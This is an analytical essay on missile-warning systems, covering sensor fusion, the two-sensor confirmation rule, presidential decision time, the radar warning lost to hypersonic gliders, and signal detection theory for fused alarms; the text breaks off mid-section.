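# Automated sensor fusion and human decision time in missile warning

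## How a missile warning reaches the people who decide

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and crews for detecting missile launches and determining whether an attack is under way. The United States, Russia and China each operate one. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs to guard against surprise nuclear attack, and armed forces now also use some of the same equipment to protect troops and cities from shorter-range missiles.

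An air-defence crew that receives a missile warning has to decide whether to fire an interceptor, a missile that destroys an incoming missile or aircraft. A head of government may have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in reply to an attack. Each decision has a decision window, the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a given action is still possible. These windows last minutes at most, and sometimes seconds. Faster weapons are shortening them while militaries hand more of the combining and classifying of sensor data to artificial intelligence (AI). These changes make it important to understand what people in the chain do at present.

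### From the rocket plume to the president

When an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from a silo in Russia, its engines burn for several minutes and produce a plume hot enough for infrared sensors in orbit to detect. The United States looks for such plumes with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites first deployed in 2011 and now operated by the Space Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists the next recipients as NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America; Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces; and the command centre at the Pentagon.

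Machines have done nearly all the work up to this point, but now a crew has to judge whether the report is valid. The best public account of that job is a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the command released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a real launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the missile's origin and direction whether it threatens anyone the system protects. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

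Its drafters wrote that crews can adjust how readily they report, but that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Reporting on weaker evidence produces more false alarms (warnings of attack when there is none), while requiring stronger evidence risks a miss, a real attack that the system or its crew fails to report. Crews get plenty of practice, at least on the easy cases. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missile launches in a quiet shift at the satellite control base in Colorado. In a regional war the number can reach hundreds in a day.

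If the launch looks threatening, officers begin to confer by telephone and video. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described this process to Knight-Boyle as a "graduated set of activities". Advisers first try to confirm what is happening from the warning data and any intelligence, then more senior people join, and eventually, if necessary, somebody connects the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip most of these steps. Nearly all alarms end in the early stages. Hayes reproduces counts from a 1985 naval thesis showing that only six events had reached a "threat assessment conference", even though tension was rising and conferences to evaluate possible threats had increased fourfold since the late 1970s.

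Meanwhile, the missile has climbed into view of ground radars at five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. These radars can detect objects up to 3,000 miles away and would pick up an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch point. They measure its course and predict where it will land.

Once the president is on the line, the head of Strategic Command gives an assessment of the threat and presents a set of prepared options. Other advisers may speak if the president asks them to. The Congressional Research Service explains in a companion paper on launch authority that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

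### What the software does with the reports

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is, where it is and where it is going. The software produces a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. People at every later stage of the chain work from tracks, and almost none of them look at raw sensor data.

The fusion program begins by matching sensor reports to objects. If two satellites each report a hot spot and a radar reports an echo some minutes later, the program has to determine whether the reports come from one missile or several. It predicts the present position of every object already on file and assigns each new report to the nearest prediction, measuring distance relative to the expected errors in the sensor and the prediction. A report that fits no prediction opens a new track. Mistakes at this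 step create tracks for missiles that don't exist or lose real ones. In one such mistake, which the Strategic Command instruction calls a "double release", a single launch is reported to users under two track numbers.

Next comes the path. Each measurement is slightly wrong and so is each prediction, so the program takes a weighted average of the two. In the method that the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, and in the simplest case,

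new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the squared typical error of the prediction and R that of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is typically off by 3 km and the radar by 1 km. Then K = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the estimate moves nine tenths of the way towards what the radar measured. After a few rounds the errors shrink. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity governs most of the remaining flight, so a good track also yields a good forecast of the point of impact. (Weapons that manoeuvre after burnout spoil that forecast.)

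The last step is assigning an identity. For a missile, the program can compare the plume and launch point with stored profiles of known types. For aircraft, the main aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. This step has the least evidence to draw on, because sensors can't measure intention the way they can repeatedly measure position.

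Most of this automation is old. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace it to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, which used one of the first computer networks to link early warning to the centres controlling fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Its computers turned radar returns into tracks. Engineers automated matching and path estimation with explicit equations, and part of identification with fixed rules, decades before machine learning had practical uses. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe US alerts that software classifies and escalates when the data cross preset thresholds. A threshold is the strength of evidence at which a detector, human or machine, reports an attack.

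Officials expect AI to speed up fusion and, above all, to improve classification, such as telling warheads from decoys or noticing a change in an adversary's behaviour. So when they speak of AI taking over fusion, the new part is mostly identification, which is also where crews have had the most room for judgment.

### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

The US rule for confirming an attack on the homeland, called dual phenomenology, officially requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In practice, these are infrared satellites and radar, so a satellite report alone does not count as confirmation.

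An infrared satellite and a radar have few weaknesses in common, so they are unlikely to raise the same false alarm. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, and might fool two satellites of the same design, but a radar does not respond to heat. A radar can pick up echoes from a satellite or even the Moon, but neither has a burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. If the satellite and the radar each reported a false launch on one day in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years.

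Multiplying the two sensors' error probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent. Data from both sensors travel over communication lines and through computers before anyone reads them, and a fault there can corrupt both at once. This is called a shared-cause failure. Fusion software can also cause one, because it processes both data streams.

The rule also adds delay, since the radars detect nothing for the first ten minutes or so. Published descriptions differ on what happens in those minutes. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Bruce Blair's minute-by-minute reconstruction, however, the president may be on the telephone four to nine minutes after launch, on satellite evidence alone. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*,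 a study that Congress required, suggest how to reconcile the two. They place the two-sensor test at the point where officers assess a launch as a viable threat. It is one of three checks; the others are the conference itself and human analysts, who weigh the data against the international situation. That arrangement doesn't prevent a commander from calling the president earlier. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under pressure could order a launch before any radar data arrives.

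### How many minutes remain

The middle column below follows the schedule for an attack by Russian ICBMs in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Blair was a US missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of plans for rapid launch. The right-hand column, which is not Blair's calculation, applies the same step times to a missile fired from a submarine near the US coast. The Congressional Research Service estimates that such a missile might arrive in half the thirty minutes an ICBM takes.

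| Step | ICBM from Russia (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | 1 |
| Crews report no, medium or high confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President and advisers join the call | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | as they near the coast |
| President has to give the order | 17 | 5–10 |
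| US silo missiles leave | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| Warheads begin to land | 27–30 | about 15 |

For the ICBM attack, this leaves the president about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order. In the submarine case, the deadline for the order passes before the briefing ends. Faster transmission and launch would recover a little time. Knight-Boyle reports that the Pentagon could send the order within one minute and that silo missiles could fire two minutes after receiving it, which would move the deadline to about minute twelve. Coastal radars would also help. In *MX Missile Basing*, written for Congress in 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to predict the points of impact within minutes of the missiles' approach. Even so, a president would have to choose almost as soon as the briefing ended.

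Other estimates of the president's share of the time in the ICBM case vary widely, and none is official. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, puts it at no more than twelve, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The estimates differ because each author allots different amounts of time to confirming the attack and to launching missiles in response.

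Officials already disagreed about launching missiles on warning when radars were the only sensors. The first missile-warning radars, of the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, describes a 1961 letter in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and others, send the order and launch some of the missiles. Analysts on the National Security Council's staff had doubted that the radars could give high confidence, and thought it essential not to fire missiles that nobody could recall in response to a false warning.

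All these schedules assume that the president wants to fire the silo missiles before they are hit. Launching nuclear missiles after warning of an attack but before its warheads land is commonly called "launch under attack" or "launch on warning". During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, though according to Blair the air force used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation.

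Chambers and colleagues object that such timelines make launching look like the natural end of the sequence. They point out that a president can always wait, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. Missile submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate later. The objection is sound within limits. Minute seventeen is the deadline only for launching the silo missiles before they are hit. Retaliation would remain possible long afterwards, provided that the president or a successor could still reach the forces.

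### Two decisions with different deadlines

An interceptor crew has limited time to wait for better evidence, because it cannot stop a missile that has passed the point where an interceptor can reach it. Short-range missiles may fly for only a few minutes, so one may hit before better evidence arrives.

The Strategic Command instruction sets different standards for homeland and theatre warning. Reports of an attack on the homeland must be timely, accurate and "unambiguous", because "there is little room for error". For theatre warning, which protects forces and allies within a region, commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning. Despite its name, this means prioritising the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

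The same trade-off appears in small procedures. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, to guard against sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

It would be reckless to run theatre and nuclear warning at the same threshold, because their errors have such different consequences. A false theatre warning sends people to shelters and perhaps wastes an interceptor, while a late one may get them killed. The worst false alarm in air defence is labelling a friendly or civilian aircraft as a threat, which can kill everyone aboard. A false alarm that ended in a nuclear launch could start the war it warned of, and no one can recall or disarm the missiles after firing.

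However, Hayes points out that theatre and homeland warning use the same infrared satellites and ground facilities, so bad data or a computer fault could reach both. The upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain likewise send their tracks to both the nuclear warning system and missile defence, so the same track can inform two decisions when only one of them can tolerate error.

People also have different roles in the two decisions. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Some air-defence systems can work either way, since a crew facing many missiles at once may be unable to approve each shot. US policy is to keep a person in the loop for nuclear weapons, and the 2022 review of nuclear policy extended this to "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision.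 Read literally, the word "informing" means the policy covers the warning as well as the order.

In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment listed, as a logical possibility, a set of responses that the president would choose in advance and that would go ahead once certain warning data arrived, unless the president vetoed them. Technicians could even have wired these responses into the missile force. The human would have been only "on the loop", able to stop a nuclear launch without having to approve it at the time. The office considered this arrangement because time was short, but did not recommend it.

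### Russia and China

Soviet planners at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor to justify it. According to the National Security Archive, the idea became more plausible by the early 1980s, and Blair argued that it later became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy. There is little documentary evidence, but remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 suggest a posture of counter-strike on warning. Like the United States, Russia has two layers of sensors, infrared satellites and radars. Since 2015 it has been replacing its Soviet-era satellites with a series called Tundra, and it has put newer Voronezh radars around its borders. In May 2024 a conventional attack by Ukrainian drones damaged the radar station at Armavir, in the south. Saltini and colleagues describe the wider command system as vast and decades old, and say that Russia, like the United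 States, has the problem of replacing ageing parts without ever switching the whole system off.

China developed missile warning later than the United States and Russia. For decades it kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which required missiles that could survive the attack but not fast warning. It now has infrared satellites and large ground radars, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it build a missile warning system. The US Defense Department believes China is working towards a launch-on-warning posture under the name "early warning counterstrike". China's command system is simpler than the American or Russian one, and Saltini and colleagues think this is an advantage because China can install current technology without fitting it to Cold War hardware. There is no public information on how Chinese crews check a warning or whether they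 need confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Hayes considers that sort of ignorance dangerous in itself and argues that nuclear-armed states should show one another their warning procedures, since they lack even a common vocabulary for discussing a false alarm.

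## How much warning time hypersonic weapons take away

The timetable for an ICBM attack is based on a ballistic missile, which coasts through space after its engines stop, giving radars time to find it. Hypersonic weapons spend much of their flight inside the atmosphere, at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The fastest kind is the hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that a rocket releases to glide and manoeuvre without power through the upper atmosphere. Hypersonic cruise missiles keep an engine running.

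Many analysts worry that hypersonic weapons leave a defender less time to react. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), for example, warned that they "compress the timelines for a response by a nation under attack". RAND compared their speed with that of traditional cruise missiles, which need more than an hour to fly 1,000 km, while a hypersonic missile needs roughly ten minutes. However, nuclear warning systems mostly watch for ballistic missiles, which have flown at hypersonic speeds for decades. The Congressional Research Service explains that the key difference between a glider and a ballistic warhead is the glider's ability to change course after release, not its speed.

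### Gliders and ballistic missiles over the same distance

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares the two weapons by simulating both on the same rocket. The simulated glider is based on the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2, an experimental craft that the United States flew in 2010 and 2011. It has a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, which *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) estimated from the flight data. The glider levels off ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at a height of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second. Air resistance then slows it continuously. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

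A ballistic warhead meets almost no air for most of its flight, but it travels farther than a glider. To reach a target 8,100 km away on the most fuel-efficient path, it climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth. The extra distance delays the warhead slightly more than air resistance delays the glider. Tracy and Wright's figures imply flight times of roughly 26 minutes for the glider and 29 for the ballistic missile. The same missile would arrive before the glider if it flew a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that uses extra fuel to save time. Tracy and Wright therefore reject as false the claim that hypersonic weapons will shorten delivery times between the United States, Russia and China.

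I think that word is a little strong.

The glider arrives about three minutes sooner than a missile on the standard path, which Blair's schedule assumes. The depressed trajectory is an old possibility that planners have tended to discount. In an assessment of Soviet submarine missiles, the CIA (1982) thought that Moscow might move a few submarines closer to American targets to save time, but that the missiles would probably still fly standard paths.

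Submarine-launched missiles weaken the claim that short warning is new. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that a submarine missile on a low path could arrive in about the time bombers need to escape and silo missiles need to launch. Even on a standard path, a missile fired from near the US coast takes only about 15 minutes, well under the glider's 26 minutes.

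Official figures for newer weapons fit the same pattern. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives flight times of roughly 15 to 30 minutes over thousands of kilometres, and concludes that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads could offer a similar mix of speed, accuracy and range. According to the trade site iHLS, US Army officials say the army's glider can cover its full range of about 3,500 km in under 20 minutes. An ordinary ballistic missile would take about 17 minutes to travel the same distance.

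### The radar horizon

The larger loss is in radar warning. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. The greatest distance at which a ground radar can detect an object follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If R is the Earth's radius, h the object's height and d the distance along the line that just grazes the ground, then

(R + h)² = R² + d², so d ≈ √(2Rh) when h is much smaller than R.

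With R at 6,371 km, a glider at 50 km comes into view about 800 km away. A ballistic warhead at 700 km comes into view about 3,000 km away. (The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, which adds a little to the distance for low objects.)

At 3 km per second, the glider would cover those 800 km in under four and a half minutes. That overstates the warning time, because a glider has to sink into denser air as it slows, and radar can't detect a lower glider from as far away. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that has slowed to 3.5 km per second flies at an altitude of about 37 km. A radar could detect it from just under 700 km, a little over three minutes before it arrives.

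The table applies the same geometry to five weapons. The times are approximate and assume that a satellite detects the launch after one minute and that a radar is beside the target.

| Weapon and distance | Total flight (minutes) | Time left at satellite detection (minutes) | Time left at radar detection (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM on a standard path, 8,100 km | 29 | 28 | 13 |
| Long-range glider, 8,100 km | 26 | 25 | 3 |
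| Submarine missile on a low path, 2,000 km | 8 | 7 | 3–4 |
| Ballistic missile on a standard path, 1,200 km | 9–10 | 8–9 | 8 |
| Glider at Mach 5 to 10, 1,200 km | 7–13 | 6–12 | 4–7 |

Over intercontinental range, a glider gives the defender three minutes less satellite warning and ten minutes less radar warning than a ballistic missile. The submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory gives about as little radar warning as the glider, because it also stays close to the ground.

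For the United States, the loss of radar warning time matters most because of the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. A glider that stayed out of radar range until it neared its target would appear on radar at about minute 23, six minutes after Blair's deadline for ordering the silo missiles to launch. The president would have to decide on infrared evidence alone or give up the option of launching under attack.

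This may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, some US radars are far forward, in places such as Greenland and Alaska, and would detect a glider sooner if it passed within several hundred kilometres, although it may be able to steer around them. Second, an attack large enough to threaten the whole silo force would probably include many ballistic missiles, which the radars would detect as usual. Late confirmation is more likely to be a problem in a small attack, such as a few gliders aimed at command centres.

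### Whether satellites can follow the glide

Satellites can detect the launch of a long-range glider, since it needs a rocket as large as an ICBM's. The serious dispute is about what happens after the rocket burns out.

Tracy and Wright argue that the heat of the glide makes the weapon detectable. They calculated surface temperatures well above 1,000 °C for most of a long flight, whereas a ballistic missile coasting through space is typically below about 27 °C. They then compared the glider's infrared output with the sensitivity of US satellites. For the older Defense Support Program satellites, they used a detection limit that other researchers had inferred from the satellites' detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A glider starting at 6 km per second would stay above that limit for its first 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three quarters of its maximum glide range. For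 the newer Space-Based Infrared System, they estimated that it would stay visible for almost the whole glide.

US defence officials have been much more pessimistic. The Washington Times (2022), reporting on a Congressional Research Service study, quoted them as saying that existing ground and space sensors are "insufficient to detect and track hypersonic weapons". The same study described hypersonic targets as 10 to 20 times harder to detect than conventional ballistic missiles from geostationary orbit, where the main warning satellites sit.

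These positions are partly compatible, because an object can be far fainter than a rocket plume and still be bright enough to detect, and detecting a hot spot is easier than tracking it accurately. Tracy and Wright's estimate for the newer satellites is also uncertain. The satellites' real performance is secret, so Tracy and Wright relied on a 2004 study of a hypothetical sensor with similar features and assumed that it looked straight down at the glider. Officials know the real figures, but they were also asking for money to build replacements. The Congressional Research Service (2023) records a request for almost $500 million in one year for one batch of tracking satellites meant to follow hypersonic weapons from lower orbits.

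Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully. Even if they are right about visibility, confirmation would remain a problem, because the satellites that detect the launch and follow the glide both use infrared. More infrared data would make a track more reliable, but it would not meet the US requirement for a second kind of sensor.

### Where the weapon will land

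Crews can track a glider without knowing where it is going. The Congressional Research Service expects that the United States would detect the booster's launch but would be unable to predict the glider's path. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Space Sensors and Missile Defense* (2023) adds that changes in a payload's speed also make its time of impact harder to forecast.

A glider that turns with a sideways acceleration of one third of gravity will be about 6 km off its straight-line course after one minute and about 150 km off after five. In the fusion formula, this makes P, the squared error of the prediction, large, so K moves close to 1 and the software relies almost entirely on the latest measurement. The track can still show the glider's present position accurately if measurements keep arriving, but it is much less useful for predicting which city or base is in danger.

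Physics limits how far the weapon can stray. To turn, a glider rolls and directs some of its lift sideways, which leaves less lift to hold it up, so it loses height and speed faster. Tracy and Wright calculated how far it could still go after becoming too faint for a modern infrared satellite to detect. By then it has slowed to 1.6 km per second and can move at most 200 km to the side and 400 km forward, which leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania. That is precise enough for a president to be told that the weapon is heading for the eastern United States, but it is a very large area for an air-defence commander with a few batteries to place.

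Earlier in the flight, a glider's possible targets cover a far wider area, so warning crews can infer much less from its direction about whom it threatens. Ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads create some of the same uncertainty, but only near the end of the flight, because the warheads can't turn much before re-entering the atmosphere.

### Shorter ranges and nuclear neighbours

Over shorter distances, every missile leaves little warning time, and how much gliding reduces it depends on the glider's speed. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, a 2023 follow-up, Wright and Tracy calculated that a glider flies at an altitude of about 28 km at Mach 5 and 38 km at Mach 10. A radar beside the target could detect the Mach 5 glider from about 600 km away, more than six minutes before it arrived, and the Mach 10 glider from about 700 km away, less than four minutes before it arrived. A ballistic missile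 fired from 1,200 km away would give about eight minutes of radar warning, so the Mach 10 glider halves the warning time and the Mach 5 glider reduces it much less.

Attackers have a reason to choose fast gliders, because Wright and Tracy found that gliders have to stay well above Mach 5 to evade the best existing defences near their targets. Hypersonic cruise missiles probably take away less warning time, since Tracy and Wright judged in their earlier paper that these missiles are unlikely to match the speeds of gliders.

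Hypersonic gliders reduce interceptor crews' chances to fire as well as their radar warning time. The long-range US interceptors that hit ballistic missiles in space cannot engage targets below an altitude of about 100 km, and THAAD, which hits warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere, cannot engage below about 40 km. A glider slower than about Mach 10 stays below both limits. That leaves systems such as Patriot, which protect small areas and engage at short range. Satellite warning may give people several minutes to reach shelter, but a crew may have only one chance to fire, near the end of the flight. At 2 km per second, a weapon crosses the last 50 km in 25 seconds.

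People use the word "hypersonic" loosely, which makes it easy to read too much into combat experience. Russia has fired its Kinzhal missile, which reportedly reaches Mach 10, at Ukraine since 2022. Wright and Tracy classify it as a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, with fins to steer it during re-entry. Its combat record is therefore better evidence about manoeuvring ballistic missiles than about gliders that stay low for most of their flight.

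Neighbouring nuclear powers had little warning time even before gliders existed. Delhi and Islamabad are less than 700 km apart, and an ordinary ballistic missile covers that distance in six or seven minutes. A Mach 5 glider would take slightly longer, while a Mach 10 glider might take four or five minutes. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have infrared warning satellites, so radar may be both their first notice of an attack and their only means of confirming it. For a country without such satellites, a fast glider fired from 1,200 km away would cut the total warning time from about eight minutes to about four.

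## What signal detection theory says about fused warnings

A crew that loses minutes of warning has to decide on less evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly for radar, can be used to calculate how much worse the crew's decisions become. The theory covers any detector that sorts events into attacks and everything else, whether a sensor, a program, a person or a whole warning centre. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, credit it with measuring separately how good the detector's evidence is and how readily the detector reports an attack, which people tend to lump together as "accuracy".

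### Hits, misses and the threshold

A real attack that a detector reports is a hit, and one that it fails to report is a miss. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the detector reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks, not the share of its alarms that are false.

Imagine that the detector boils its evidence about each event down to one score. Attacks score higher than harmless events on average, but noise makes the scores overlap. The threshold is the score at which the detector says "attack". Its sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the gap between the two averages, counted in standard deviations of the noise. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

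d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(99%) = 2.33 and z(1%) = −2.33. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless events has a d′ of about 4.7.

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and leaves d′ unchanged. The trade-off between false alarms and misses holds only when the evidence is fixed, and a better sensor or more time can reduce both. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US navy lieutenant, treats the trade-off as unavoidable.

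The theory also gives the best place for the threshold, as a likelihood ratio: the number of times more probable the evidence is if an attack is under way than if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

likelihood ratio > (probability of no attack ÷ probability of attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The probabilities are those from before the new evidence arrived. They depend on the base rate, which is the share of real attacks among all the events the system has to judge. Each cost is how much more harm the wrong decision does than the right one.

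If half the fast objects approaching a city under bombardment are missiles, and letting one through is 100 times worse than wasting an interceptor, the best threshold for the city's air-defence crew is 1 × 1/100 = 0.01. The crew should then fire even when the evidence suggests fairly strongly that an object is not a missile. If the object might be an airliner, a false alarm may be as bad as a miss or worse, which would raise the threshold at least a hundredfold.

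On an ordinary day, the odds against a nuclear attack are enormous. A miss may also do less harm than a false alarm, because submarines at sea could still retaliate. If so, both factors raise the threshold for treating a warning as real. In a crisis the odds against an attack shrink and the threshold should fall with them, so the same satellite report can reasonably be treated differently in different weeks. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies this kind of test to records of past wars and finds that wars with nuclear-scale death tolls pose a growing risk even as their probability falls. A low base rate is therefore not enough to set the threshold without weighing the harm from each kind of error.

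Standard signal detection theory assumes that an event either is an attack or isn't. A missile test that passes over a neighbouring country and a single missile fired without authority both fit this assumption badly. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a version of the theory in which an event can count as a signal to some degree.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose that one event in a million is an attack, and that a sensor reports 99% of attacks and one in 10,000 harmless events. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The table covers 100 million events, of which 100 are attacks.

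| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two fully independent sensors agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but 1% of false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sensors agree, but 10% of false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

Harmless events outnumber attacks by a million to one, so even a sensor that mistakes only one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack will be wrong in 99 of every 100 alarms it raises. Requiring a second sensor to agree eliminates almost all of these false alarms, provided that the two never fail together.

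Shared-cause failures are hard to eliminate with better sensors. In the third row, 100 of the 101 false alarms come from the shared cause. If engineers made each sensor's own errors ten times rarer but left the shared fault alone, an alarm would still be right only about half the time. It is more useful to look for whatever the two data streams have in common.

### Half the time, six times the false alarms

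Suppose that a detector receives independent evidence at a steady rate. Doubling the time doubles the gap between the average attack and the average harmless event. Random errors partly cancel one another, so the noise grows only by the square root of two. Sensitivity therefore grows with the square root of time:

d′ after time t = d′ after time T × √(t/T).

If a full decision window gives a sensitivity (d′) of 4 on the puzzling events that remain after routine screening, and commanders insist on a 99% hit rate, the threshold has to sit 2.33 standard deviations below the average attack. That is 1.67 above the average harmless event, so about 5% of harmless events cross it. Halving the window reduces d′ to 4/√2 = 2.83. Keeping the 99% hit rate then puts the threshold only 0.5 standard deviations above the average harmless event, and about 31% of harmless events cross it. If commanders hold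 the false-alarm rate at 5% instead, misses rise from 1% to about 12%.

The square-root rule fails if the errors persist. An exercise recording that somebody has fed into the live system, as happened in 1979, looks just as convincing in the sixth minute as in the first. If any two readings have errors with a correlation of ρ, then n readings multiply d′ by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, ten readings improve d′ by a factor of 2.3, rather than the 3.2 they would give if they were independent. Even an unlimited number of readings could not raise that factor above 3.2.

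Much of the evidence may also arrive at once, as it does when radars first detect an incoming missile. If the decision window closes just before then, officers lose far more evidence than the rule predicts, which is why late radar confirmation of gliders matters so much. Cutting the minutes they spend waiting for a telephone line loses no evidence.

A detector does not need the whole window for every event. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio as data arrive and stops when the ratio passes an upper limit (attack) or a lower one (no attack). Clear cases finish early, so a shorter window hurts ambiguous cases most. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* studies a similar choice, in which an intelligence analyst can alert a leader now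 or wait for more signals. In that paper, the choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent and how fast the crisis is moving.

### The rule for fusing yes-or-no reports

In 1986 the engineers Z. Chair and Pramod Varshney worked out the best way to combine several detectors that each report only "attack" or "no attack". Each report earns points according to the detector's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

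- log(H/F) for a report of an attack;
- log((1 − H)/(1 − F)) for a report of no attack, which is a negative number.

The fusion program adds these to log(probability of attack ÷ probability of no attack) and declares an attack if the total exceeds log(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss), which is zero when the two costs are equal. As *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains, the rule amounts to a weighted vote in which the most reliable detectors count most. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses the same rule to combine detectors of infection in newborn babies.

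In base-ten logarithms, the base rate starts the total at −6. For the illustrative sensors, a report of an attack adds 4 and a report of no attack subtracts 2. One positive report therefore brings the total to −2, or odds of 100 to 1 against an attack, and two bring it to +2, or 100 to 1 in favour. If one sensor reports an attack and the other reports none, the total is −4. For these sensors on an ordinary day, the American insistence on two kinds of sensor therefore follows from the arithmetic. In a crisis where one event in 1,000 might be an attack, the total starts at −3, and a single positive report makes an attack ten times more likely than not.

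*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) lists three conditions the rule needs to be optimal: fixed yes-or-no decisions, errors that are independent given the true state, and known error probabilities. The last two can't be guaranteed in missile warning. If 1% of false alarms have a shared cause, two positive reports are worth about 6 points together instead of 8, and the true total is close to zero. Software that assumes independence would then display a 99% chance of attack when the real chance was 49%.

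Designers who distrust their estimates of the base rate and of the harm from each type of error can use the Neyman–Pearson method, which maximises the hit rate without exceeding a false-alarm rate that someone must first judge tolerable.

Reducing each sensor's evidence to yes or no also discards information. Suppose each sensor reports an attack only when its likelihood ratio passes 5,000, and on one event both reach 2,000. Both report "no attack", and the vote counts as strong evidence against one. But independent likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is 4 million, which makes an attack four times as likely as not even at a base rate of one in a million. Passing on graded readings avoids this loss. However, *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) states that, for the detectors it studies, the best rule for graded readings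 requires advance knowledge of the signal's strength, which nobody has in practice.

### A machine alarm with a person behind it

A fusion program usually reports to a person who has to decide whether to believe it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* traces the study of such human-machine pairs to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964 and credits the first detailed analysis to Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Sorkin and Woods considered factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor makes preprogrammed decisions about whether the process is normal and a human monitor investigates when alerted.

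If the person looks only when the machine raises an alarm, the rates multiply:

hit rate of the pair = machine's hit rate × share of true alarms the person accepts;

false-alarm rate of the pair = machine's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms the person accepts.

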